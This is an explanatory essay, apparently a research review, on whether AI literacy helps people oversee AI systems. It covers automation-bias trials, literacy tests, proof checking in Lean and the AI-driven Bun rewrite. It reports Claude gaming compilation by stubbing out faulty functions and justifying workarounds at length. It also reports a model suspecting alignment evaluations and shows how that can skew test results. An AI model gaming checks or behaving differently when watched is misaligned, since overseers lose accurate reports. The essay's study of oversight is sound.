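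Highlighting had the least effect, although it was the only one of the three that pointed to particular parts of an answer. It coloured words the model had generated with low confidence, which aren't necessarily wrong. A model may have low confidence in choosing between "thus" and "therefore" in a sound argument, then state a false conclusion with high confidence. As for the reminder, Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it once they have seen it often enough.

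*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of giving people more information about each case. The AI's advice drew on several kinds of data and was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what each kind of data suggested, with explanations. The extra information raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of wrong advice they followed from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent.

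People made the right choice about whether to follow the AI 66.9 per cent of the time with the extra information and 61.8 per cent without it. This gain may not reflect better judgement. The AI was right in three quarters of the trials, so anyone who agreed with it more often would improve, and someone who accepted everything without reading it would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

Another approach is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail, which is close to what human-factors researchers recommend. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this hasn't fully succeeded so far and investigates why. Stringham and colleagues sorted the questions in two datasets by type and found sizeable groups on which a language model often failed, so there were patterns to teach. But automatic methods for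 discovering such groups gave mixed results, so users in earlier experiments may have learned patterns that didn't match the model's real weaknesses. They propose testing whether people can use the patterns to predict the model's errors, to check whether the teaching has worked before anyone relies on it.

LUMS has also registered a trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that combines general and specific information. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah, one group of physicians first sees how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then sees a coloured signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence. The other group sees only the recommendations. Half of all the recommendations contain deliberate errors. Because the first group receives both aids, the design can't separate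 the effect of knowing the overall accuracy from that of the signals.

### What separates the results

Three of the studies give enough figures to compare how much good and bad advice people accepted. For the French pupils, "advice" means the suggested prompts.

| Study | Bad advice accepted, without → with the teaching or aid | Good advice accepted, without → with | d′, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
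| Estonian students, four-minute text | 55.9% → 48.7% | 80.9% → 63.2% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
| French pupils, two-hour workshop | 66.7% → 51.5% | 79.2% → 74.4% | 0.28 → 0.53 |
| Advice with details and explanations | 56.2% → 64.6% | 67.8% → 77.4% | 0.31 → 0.38 |

Only the workshop made people accept bad advice less often without making them accept good advice much less often. The text made people reject both kinds more often, and the detailed advice made them accept both more often. Because the studies also differ in age group, task and AI system, the comparison can only suggest which features of the teaching matter.

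Practice is the most plausible explanation for the difference. The French pupils used other subjects to practise the techniques the test later required, and they had a live chatbot to try them on. The Estonian students read about such techniques but then couldn't use them. This fits what Scribner and Cole found among the Vai.

The amount of teaching explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. It ranged from four minutes to twenty hours, but the longest course had no untrained comparison group. An employer can't conclude from these trials that two hours is enough or that twenty is too few.

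A general warning sometimes works better than specific information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts studies partly by whether people received cues about a category of tasks or about a particular output. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar cases belongs in the first group and Bo and colleagues' highlighting in the second, yet the warning worked better. A cue's usefulness seems to depend on how closely it matches the system's actual errors. For the recruiter, "look again at applicants with career breaks" is a good cue if the system misjudges those applicants, while a coloured score beside every name may be a poor one.

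### Errors in half the cases and errors in two per cent

Researchers have a good reason for making the advice wrong so often. If errors were rarer, participants would have to judge many more outputs. Suppose a course raises the share of wrong outputs that people catch from 50 to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement, a study needs each group to judge about 170 wrong outputs, even if every judgement counts as independent. If half of the outputs are wrong, each group has to judge 340 outputs, which takes 17 hours at three minutes each. If 2 per cent are wrong, as in the improved screening system, each group has to judge 8,500 outputs, which takes 425 hours.

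But frequent errors make suspicion look much less harmful than it is. If the small drop in over-reliance among the Estonian students was real, and people behaved the same way whatever the error rate, the text would lead them to catch 36 more errors and reject 89 more sound outputs among 1,000 outputs of which half were wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 were wrong, they would catch one or two more errors and reject 174 more sound outputs. Some people might accept that trade-off when half the outputs are wrong, but hardly anyone would want it when only 20 are.

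Warning signals have the same problem. A red light might, for example, appear beside 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, 89 per cent of the red lights mark real errors, but if only 2 per cent are wrong, that share falls to 14 per cent. Physicians who learned to obey the light in a trial with the higher error rate would be mistaken most of the time if they obeyed it at work with the lower one, and those who noticed this might start ignoring it.

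People probably behave differently at different error rates, too. With four wrong answers among eight puzzles in random order, 93 per cent of the Estonian students would have seen a wrong answer by the third puzzle. A recruiter checking the improved system would have to read about 35 outputs for an even chance of seeing an error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answer each time. The recruiter almost never learns the right answer, and the paper points out that such feedback may be rare outside experiments, because people mostly ask about things they don't know.

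A run of correct outputs can also build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Knowledge of the task clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. If ten correct suggestions are enough to make a system credible, an overseer who has seen several hundred may barely check the next one.

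This matters more as AI systems improve. Most of these trials used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and current models seldom fail on puzzles meant for 14-year-olds. Overseers increasingly have to catch rare mistakes. These trials can't show whether a course that helps when half the answers are wrong would also help these overseers, or whether its effect would disappear once they stop expecting mistakes.

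### A trial that would settle the question

A large employer could test this by randomly assigning 200 recruiters who use the same screening system to four groups of 50. One group would take a general AI literacy course that included practice as well as reading. Another would get a briefing on the system and practise on its past mistakes. A third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. Recruiters who missed either part would spend the same hours on unrelated training, such as interview technique, so that time away from work wouldn't explain any differences between the groups.

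Each recruiter would then check 200 of the system's decisions over several weeks, mixed in with ordinary work. The decisions would come from vacancies that had already closed, so no applicant could lose a job through the experiment. The recruiters would know that some files were old, but not which. About four of the 200 decisions each recruiter checked would be wrong, and these would be the system's own mistakes rather than planted errors. To identify them, a panel of experienced recruiters would read every file beforehand without seeing the system's decision.

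With these numbers, the recruiters who had taken the general course would face about 400 wrong decisions in total, as would those who hadn't. This should be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of errors caught, though the difference would have to be somewhat larger if recruiters vary a lot in skill. The checking would take each recruiter ten hours, or 2,000 hours altogether, about one person's working year. That is a lot for an experiment, but not for a company that plans to train thousands of people.

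The employer would count how many wrong and how many right decisions each group overruled, and calculate d′ and the criterion from these counts. It would not tell recruiters during the trial which of their judgements were correct, because nobody tells them at work. It would also record whether they opened each file and how long they spent on it. Better teaching might help if trained recruiters opened the files but misjudged them, but if they didn't open them, the employer would do better to change the working day.

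The employer should repeat the test three months later to see what people have retained, and again after the vendor updates the system. The test after the update would be the fairest test of the general course, because part of the briefing would be out of date. If general literacy works as its supporters expect, recruiters who had taken both the course and the briefing would catch more of the new errors than those who had only the briefing.

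## Whether people who score as AI-literate judge AI better

Few employers would run a months-long trial with 200 recruiters before deciding who may supervise a screening system. A twenty-minute AI literacy test would be far more convenient. If AI literacy makes people fit for oversight, people who score well on the test should also judge AI better. *Meta AI literacy scale* lists personnel selection as a practical use of these tests, but warns that nobody can make an informed decision with a test of doubtful validity.

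### What the tests measure

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 22 studies of 16 scales. People rate their own abilities on 13 of the scales, and only three test what they know or can do. Answers within each scale were generally consistent, so someone who agreed with one statement tended to agree with similar ones. This suggests that the questions measure something in common, though it may not be literacy. Only a few researchers had checked whether a scale gives the same person the same score twice, or whether scores rise after teaching.

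None of them had estimated measurement error, which is how far one person's score may be from their true level. A researcher comparing the averages of two large groups can often do without this figure, but an employer who sets a pass mark of 70 needs it to tell whether a recruiter who scores 66 is really worse than one who scores 74.

*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples from a 12-item self-report scale, on which people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. One statement, about a product the person has used for a while, is "I can evaluate the capabilities and limitations of an AI application or product". This is close to the recruiter's job, but a recruiter who wrongly believed they could do it would also choose 7.

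A test with right and wrong answers avoids that problem. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, wrote one for schoolteachers in Taiwan. In one question, teachers choose which of four tasks about a video game needs a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied. The right answer is brainstorming new character designs, because the other three tasks (a guide to the maps, a list of the characters' abilities and a step-by-step strategy) need accuracy more than variety.

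The 288 teachers who completed both parts of the survey also rated themselves on much the same topics as the test. Their ratings correlated only weakly with their test scores, at between 0.07 and 0.24 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI correlated at 0.10 with their scores on questions about what AI can do. Neither measure is perfectly reliable, which weakens any correlation, but correcting for this would raise even the highest figure only to about 0.3.

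Zhang and colleagues also grouped the teachers by their pattern of scores. Among the 186 who had learned about AI literacy, they found a group of 75 who rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below on the test. No such group appeared among the 102 teachers without that experience, although 30 of them were low on both measures. AI literacy lessons may raise confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers may be more likely to sign up for them.

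An employer should therefore ignore self-ratings when choosing an overseer. The knowledge test is better, but knowing about temperature settings wouldn't help the recruiter, who probably can't change them in the screening system.

### Rating one's own work with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) compared people's AI literacy with how accurately they judged their own performance. In the first of two studies, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering.

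Participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average. In an earlier study, 3,543 people working without AI averaged 9.5 on the same problems. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. But they thought they had solved 16.5 on average, about 3.5 more than they had.

They also rated their own AI literacy on 31 statements about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. People who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their results more, with a correlation of 0.21. Someone one standard deviation above average on this part of the scale would typically overestimate by less than one problem more than an average scorer. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical application were 0.10 and 0.05, which could be due to chance. No part of the scale predicted how many problems people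 solved.

The second study included 452 people and offered them extra money for accurate estimates. Only the 245 who used ChatGPT filled in the literacy scale. Among them, technical understanding was again associated with overestimation (0.20), and this time critical appraisal was too, though only slightly (0.14).

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The study gives limited support for this because participants rated their own literacy. Those who generally think well of themselves would rate both their literacy and their results highly, whatever they knew about AI. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overrate it. A knowledge test might have given a different result.

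ChatGPT may not have caused the overestimation either. In the second study, people without AI thought they had solved 13.6 problems when they had solved 9.7, so they overestimated by about as much as those who used ChatGPT.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves the most, supposedly because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. Many people assume AI makes this worse by letting beginners produce work that looks expert.

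Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. In the first study, the lowest scorers still overestimated their results by 4.5 problems, and the highest by only 1.7. But people who solve 16 out of 20 problems have less room to overestimate, so a general tendency to guess too high could produce the same pattern. The researchers used a statistical model to separate this tendency from people's ability to sense their own level. They found signs that weak performers had less of this ability than strong ones in the groups without AI, but not among people who used AI.

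Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses this result to argue against the popular view that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch distinguishes between the quality of people's work, their understanding of it, their opinion of their own ability, and how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. AI can greatly improve the quality of people's work while barely changing their understanding of it. People then judge their ability by that work, even though AI did part of it.

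The distinction is useful for the recruiter, whose shortlists may look better because the system is good, and who may take this as proof of skill at overseeing it. But Koch presents no new data, and expects AI to make people's self-assessments less accurate. The second study doesn't support that, since people with and without AI overestimated themselves by about the same amount.

How overestimating oneself affects oversight is unclear. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. An overconfident recruiter might therefore trust an AI system too little, while one who takes credit for the system's work might trust it too much.

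### From judging oneself to judging the system

When people estimate how many problems they have solved, they are judging their own performance, but an overseer has to judge the system's. A recruiter could greatly overestimate the quality of their own work and still notice every applicant the system wrongly rejects.

Two other measurements by Fernandes and colleagues come closer to measuring oversight. After each problem, people rated their confidence in their answer. In both studies, ChatGPT users were only slightly better than chance at being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. More than half of the people in the first study described relying heavily on ChatGPT, so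 their confidence in an answer was largely confidence in what ChatGPT had told them.

People who rated themselves as AI-literate were no better at this in the first study. In the second they were slightly worse, with correlations of −0.21 for technical understanding and −0.15 for practical application. They were also more confident overall, and someone who rates nearly every answer at 95 out of 100 has little room to show which ones they doubt. The rating scale may therefore explain part of the negative result, but neither study suggests that self-rated literacy helps.

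People in the first study also judged ChatGPT's reliability by estimating how many of the 20 problems it would solve without them. They misjudged this by about as much as they misjudged their own scores. They guessed between 16 and 17 before starting and nearly 18 afterwards, but the true figure was 13.7. Working through the problems with ChatGPT had made their estimates worse, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong. The published correlations don't include these estimates, so it is unclear whether people with higher literacy scores came closer to the true figure.

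### AI knowledge and following advice

The political scientists Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

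Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, automation bias among those who know a little, and a more balanced attitude among those who know a lot.

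The percentages don't quite show this, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one and vice versa. Someone who changes their answer less often may be harder to mislead or harder to help. A more informative result is that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that were improvements rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. That looks like better discernment, at least in people who were poor at the task.

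The index is a weak measure of knowledge. Hearing about AI from friends or in the news counted towards familiarity, and using AI applications counted towards experience. Knowledge made up a fifth of the total and was measured with two quiz questions, which only 25 people answered correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also been to university. In rounds where people could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The cadets rejected right advice about as often as the comparison group, in 44.4 per cent of cases compared with 45.1 per cent.

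The cadets also had much more background in AI. When the researchers accounted for several differences between people at once, being a cadet still predicted fewer errors, but background in AI and skill in the practice rounds did not. Something else must explain the cadets' advantage, such as their military training, how West Point selects them, or the timing, since they took part in 2025 and the public in 2022.

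The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, whether human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. An overseer should care about how well others have tested a system, and a short test for recruiters could include a similar comparison.

Tully, Longoni and Appel's *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) used data from several countries and six further studies, and found that people with lower AI literacy are typically more receptive to AI. ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* explains that literacy here means objective knowledge, and receptivity means interest in having AI complete tasks. People who know less don't simply think AI more capable or more ethical; they are more likely to find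 it magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities.

This could help an overseer, since a recruiter who feels no awe may find it easier to doubt a score. But the effect depends on the task. Longoni reports a different pattern for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, and sorting CVs may be one of them. The recruiter also has to use the system, and a person who would rather not use AI might reject right outputs as readily as wrong ones, as the Estonian students did after reading about ChatGPT's faults.

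### A test built around a job

Some researchers blame the weak results on the tests. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues worked on a US Navy programme that trains people to operate and maintain robots (*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, 2025). They needed to know whether trainees could work sensibly with AI, so they began with a published test of general AI literacy.

Some of the general test's questions were out of date. One assumed that people are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another that they are better at understanding irony. Others covered things a robot operator never needs to know, such as whether natural language processing is a subfield of AI. The team dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones. The second group of 13 trainees did much better on quizzes about the course after taking it, but their scores on the revised general test did not rise significantly.

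The team had also written a multiple-choice test about realistic situations. In one question, an AI system predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, and someone is checking its predictions against engineers' reports. In many of the reports, the engineers wrote only "mechanical issue" or "general maintenance". Trainees have to see that the system may not learn well from such inconsistent records. The recruiter could face the same problem if the company had recorded only "personal reasons" when supervisors left.

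The trainees then competed against five intelligence specialists who had not taken the course. In one task, they used a phone to photograph scenes that a guard robot might see, organised the pictures into a dataset for detecting intruders, and explained their choices in writing. In another task, they drove a robot around an enclosure for three minutes at a time, photographed objects such as footballs, labelled the pictures and used them to train an image-recognition model. The team scored the model by how well it found the objects without raising false alarms.

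The table shows how closely scores on the two tests matched performance on these tasks, for the ten people who had completed everything.

| Task | Correlation with general AI literacy test | Correlation with scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and organising pictures | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Explaining the choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training the image-recognition model | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The scenario test did better on two of the three tasks, and Bogart and colleagues propose using this kind of test to assess people who will work with AI. But ten people are too few to show that it is better. The true value of the 0.70 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and that of the 0.24 correlation from about −0.5 to 0.8. The two tests also ranked people similarly, with a correlation of 0.74.

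Even with a larger sample, the tasks would be only partly relevant to oversight. The competitors collected data and trained a model, whereas an overseer has to notice when a finished system goes wrong. If the scenarios did work, the team doesn't yet know how much that was due to their naval setting and how much to requiring people to apply knowledge instead of remembering it. If the setting matters, each occupation will need its own test.

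### Choosing an overseer by test score

An employer that needs only some of its recruiters to oversee AI might give them all a literacy test and choose the top half. How much this helps depends on the correlation between test scores and the ability to catch errors. If both follow a bell curve, the results would be as follows.

| Correlation between test score and ability to catch errors | Share of those chosen who are in the better half at catching errors |
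|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 75% |

With a correlation of 0.2, choosing people by the test would be only slightly better than choosing them at random. The studies so far give no good reason to expect even a correlation that high from self-ratings or an index of AI background. A knowledge test might do better, but we can't tell from the scores of the teachers in Taiwan, because they never had to catch an AI system's errors.

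The most direct alternative is a work sample. The company could give each recruiter 40 old applications, 20 of which the system had judged wrongly, and count how many of the wrong decisions and how many of the right ones the recruiter overruled. This takes two hours and measures discernment on the actual system. The planned PISA test also measures performance on tasks instead of self-ratings, but it is for 15-year-olds.

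A work sample also has measurement error, but it is easy to calculate. If a recruiter catches 14 of the 20 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate is 46 to 88 per cent. The test could identify someone who accepts nearly everything, but it couldn't reliably separate a good overseer from an average one. With 100 wrong decisions and 100 right ones, the interval for someone who caught 70 per cent of the wrong ones would narrow to 60 to 79 per cent, but the test would take ten hours.

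It would also show only what recruiters can do when they expect errors. The company could also mix old, wrongly judged applications into the recruiters' ordinary work, as in the trial with 200 recruiters. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Scenario questions might show whether a recruiter can judge the system's reliability, which reading single files doesn't. One question could describe a vendor's evaluation that included only 12 applicants with career breaks and ask what the recruiter should conclude. Another could give two accuracy figures from groups with different proportions of suitable applicants. Researchers would have to watch people at work to find out whether those who answer such questions well also sample the rejected applications.

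To validate a literacy test, an employer would need to compare scores with a good measure of how well the same people catch errors. The trial with 200 recruiters couldn't provide that measure on its own, because about four wrong decisions each are far too few to rank individuals. Having all 200 also take the two-hour work sample would add 400 hours. The employer could then probably detect a correlation of about 0.3 between literacy scores and work sample results, and repeat the comparison after an update to see whether the test still predicted anything.

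## What an overseer can judge when the work is beyond checking

A company can test recruiters with a work sample because someone can read the old applications and identify the system's wrong decisions. AI systems increasingly do work that nobody has the ability or time to check this way. A mathematician may need months to verify a long proof, and no engineer can read a million lines of code in a week. People overseeing such work still have to decide whether to rely on it, so they need evidence beyond the work itself.

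### Relying on people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could investigate a few of these, but life is too short to investigate them all. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to believe an expert than to think for oneself. He thought this was true of experts too, and one of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work.

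Hardwig called this kind of reliance blind. Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, thought that was too pessimistic. In 2001 Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't follow the technical argument. The novice may still have five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, whether other experts agree, other people's assessments of the two experts' competence (including degrees and prizes), their interests and biases, and their track records.

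*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes Goldman's approach. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give novices better-justified beliefs.

Feinstein (2011) argues that science teaching has mostly lost touch with how people use science in daily life. Feinstein wants schools to produce "competent outsiders", who can tell when science matters to a problem they have and can get help from people who know more. In *Outside the pipeline*, Feinstein, Allen and Jenkins (2013) add that students should learn to judge scientific claims by institutional cues as well as by the evidence. An overseer seems to need much the same skills when the work is too hard to check. But scientists have employers, journals and reputations that help an outsider judge their claims, and it isn't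 obvious what replaces these cues when an AI system is the expert.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, applied to AI

When an overseer can't check the work, arguments lose most of their value as evidence. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from how well an expert answers objections, even without understanding the subject. This is a weak sign in people, since good debaters can be wrong, and a weaker one in language models, which can write a fluent defence of almost any answer.

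Agreement among experts is evidence only if they reached their views separately. Goldman noted that a hundred followers of one guru add little to what the guru said, and the same is largely true of a hundred copies of one model. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the errors in a piece of work. If they miss errors independently, only 4 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20 per cent do. Models from different companies are probably more independent than two copies of one model, although they have learned from much of the same text. An organisation could test how independent two reviewers are by planting errors and counting how many both miss.

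In theory, ratings by other people carry over best to AI systems, because laboratories, auditors and government institutes now test these systems much as examiners test doctors. But we trust a doctor's exam results partly because we know roughly what else someone who passes can do. The survey by Vafa and colleagues found that people are poor at making the same inference about language models. A rating is also less informative if the system behaves differently during the test than in ordinary use.

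An outsider can still ask about interests, at least those of the company that sells the system. The system has no salary or career to protect, but its training may have rewarded answers that please users or pass tests. This can bias it in a similar way, and no declaration of interests would reveal the bias.

Track records are the most promising evidence. Goldman pointed out that someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still look at the sky on the predicted day. An overseer can test much of what AI produces in the same way, by seeing whether a program runs or a forecast comes true. But a track record applies only to one version of a system and one kind of task, and in work like the recruiter's, no one learns the outcomes needed to complete the record.

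### When the work is too difficult

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

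Three failures in 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, is a minimum error rate, because it counts only the errors that came to light within a day. The actual rate will be unknown until mathematicians have closely examined many of the other manuscripts, which far outnumber the specialists with time to check them.

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the three that OpenAI withdrew had none. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 working years. In 2026 AI systems began to write them quickly. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem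 took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of that statement. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is true, and a reader can know this without following any of the proof. Lean has had a bug that undermined this guarantee, but such bugs are rare. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error, for example. An overseer can therefore leave the hardest part of the checking to Lean, and how persuasive the argument sounds has no effect on the result.

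A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean would still accept it as meaningful.

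Somebody would discover that mistake when they tried to prove the statement, because Lean wouldn't accept any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote the theorem for values of n that are both above 3 and below 3, the proof would be trivial because no such values exist. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't prove anything about Fermat's Last Theorem.

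OpenAI's manuscripts have a milder problem. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who read "the proof is checked in Lean" on a list of results could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

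A Lean expert can usually compare a statement with the paper fairly easily, but this sometimes takes a long time because the statement uses definitions that rest on other definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

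Proof checking also takes equipment. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until the code had compiled on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic.

Mathematics is unusual in having statements that a machine can check. "This applicant could run a warehouse shift" has no agreed formal version. The logistics company could define a good supervisor as someone who stays for a year, and check the system perfectly against that definition. But it might end up with supervisors who stay only because nobody else would hire them. Someone who knows warehouses would have to notice that the definition was wrong, just as someone who knows number theory has to notice the zero.

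### When there is too much of it

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once and writing as many as 1,300 lines a minute.

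The change added more than a million lines. Reading them at one line every two seconds would take about 70 eight-hour days, so Sumner relied mostly on other checks.

| Check | What it covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | All the code, for invalid instructions and many memory errors, except that about 4 per cent of the code is exempt from some memory checks | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
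| Bun's existing tests | Over a million individual checks on each of three operating systems | Behaviour that nobody had written a test for |
| AI reviewers | Every line, read by two separate copies of Claude that had to look for faults | Faults that both copies overlook |
| Sumner's own reading | The translation guide, the reviewers' work and "a lot of the code" | The rest of the code |

The tests were the strongest of these because they were older than the translation and didn't depend on either language. Claude could not pass them by persuading anyone. According to Sumner, all of them passed before the new code went in, and Sumner personally checked that none had been skipped or deleted.

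Sumner focused mostly on the process. When thousands of errors stopped the code from compiling, Claude began removing them by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. An overseer can notice such evasions without reading all the code, but has to know what they look like.

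Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust compiler includes it only while programmers are testing the program and leaves it out of the finished product, so the file never reached the list. Someone comparing the two lines would probably have approved the translation unless they knew this difference.

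Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the tests to catch faults in the new code when they had let so many through in the old. This is a good objection to any claim that the new program is free of faults. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, which the tests hadn't prevented. But the translation was meant only to make the new program behave like the old one, and a large set of tests is much better evidence that it does. Kelley also calls the code unreviewed, which is true only if reviews by AI and Sumner's partial reading don't count.

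Kelley asks about interests too, and remarks that Sumner's post reads almost as if a very large company had a financial stake in it. One did, as Sumner discloses at the top of the post. Kelley also has an interest, since Zig had just lost its best-known user and a regular donor. Knowing about both interests will make a reader more careful with both accounts, but it won't help them judge whether the code works.

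Other outsiders looked for evidence they could check without reading the code. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that Bun had not issued a numbered release by 27 July, 11 weeks after the last one. The number of proposed changes from Bun's automated account awaiting a decision had also risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The programmer Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a personal computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, which showed that Anthropic was already shipping the new version to customers.

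These findings are compatible. Lockwood's figures suggest that people were struggling to keep up with what the AI proposed, and Willison's search shows that the program worked well enough for Anthropic to use it widely. Both checks are good examples of lateral reading and took far less time than reading the code, but neither would have found the line that disappeared.

### When the system may know it is in a test

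Tests and track records are useful only if a system behaves the same way in use as it did when tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes good results harder to interpret, although the figure doesn't show that the model was convinced it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result.

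Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests of a model. In 960 of them the model suspects it is being tested, and it behaves well every time. In the other 40 it does not suspect this, and it misbehaves twice. The laboratory could truthfully report misbehaviour in 0.2 per cent of tests. But if the model seldom suspects a test in ordinary use, the 5 per cent rate in those 40 tests, which is 25 times as high, is a better guide to how it will behave there.

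Forty cases are also too few to rule out a failure rate of 7 per cent, even with no failures. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would add only about 40 useful cases.

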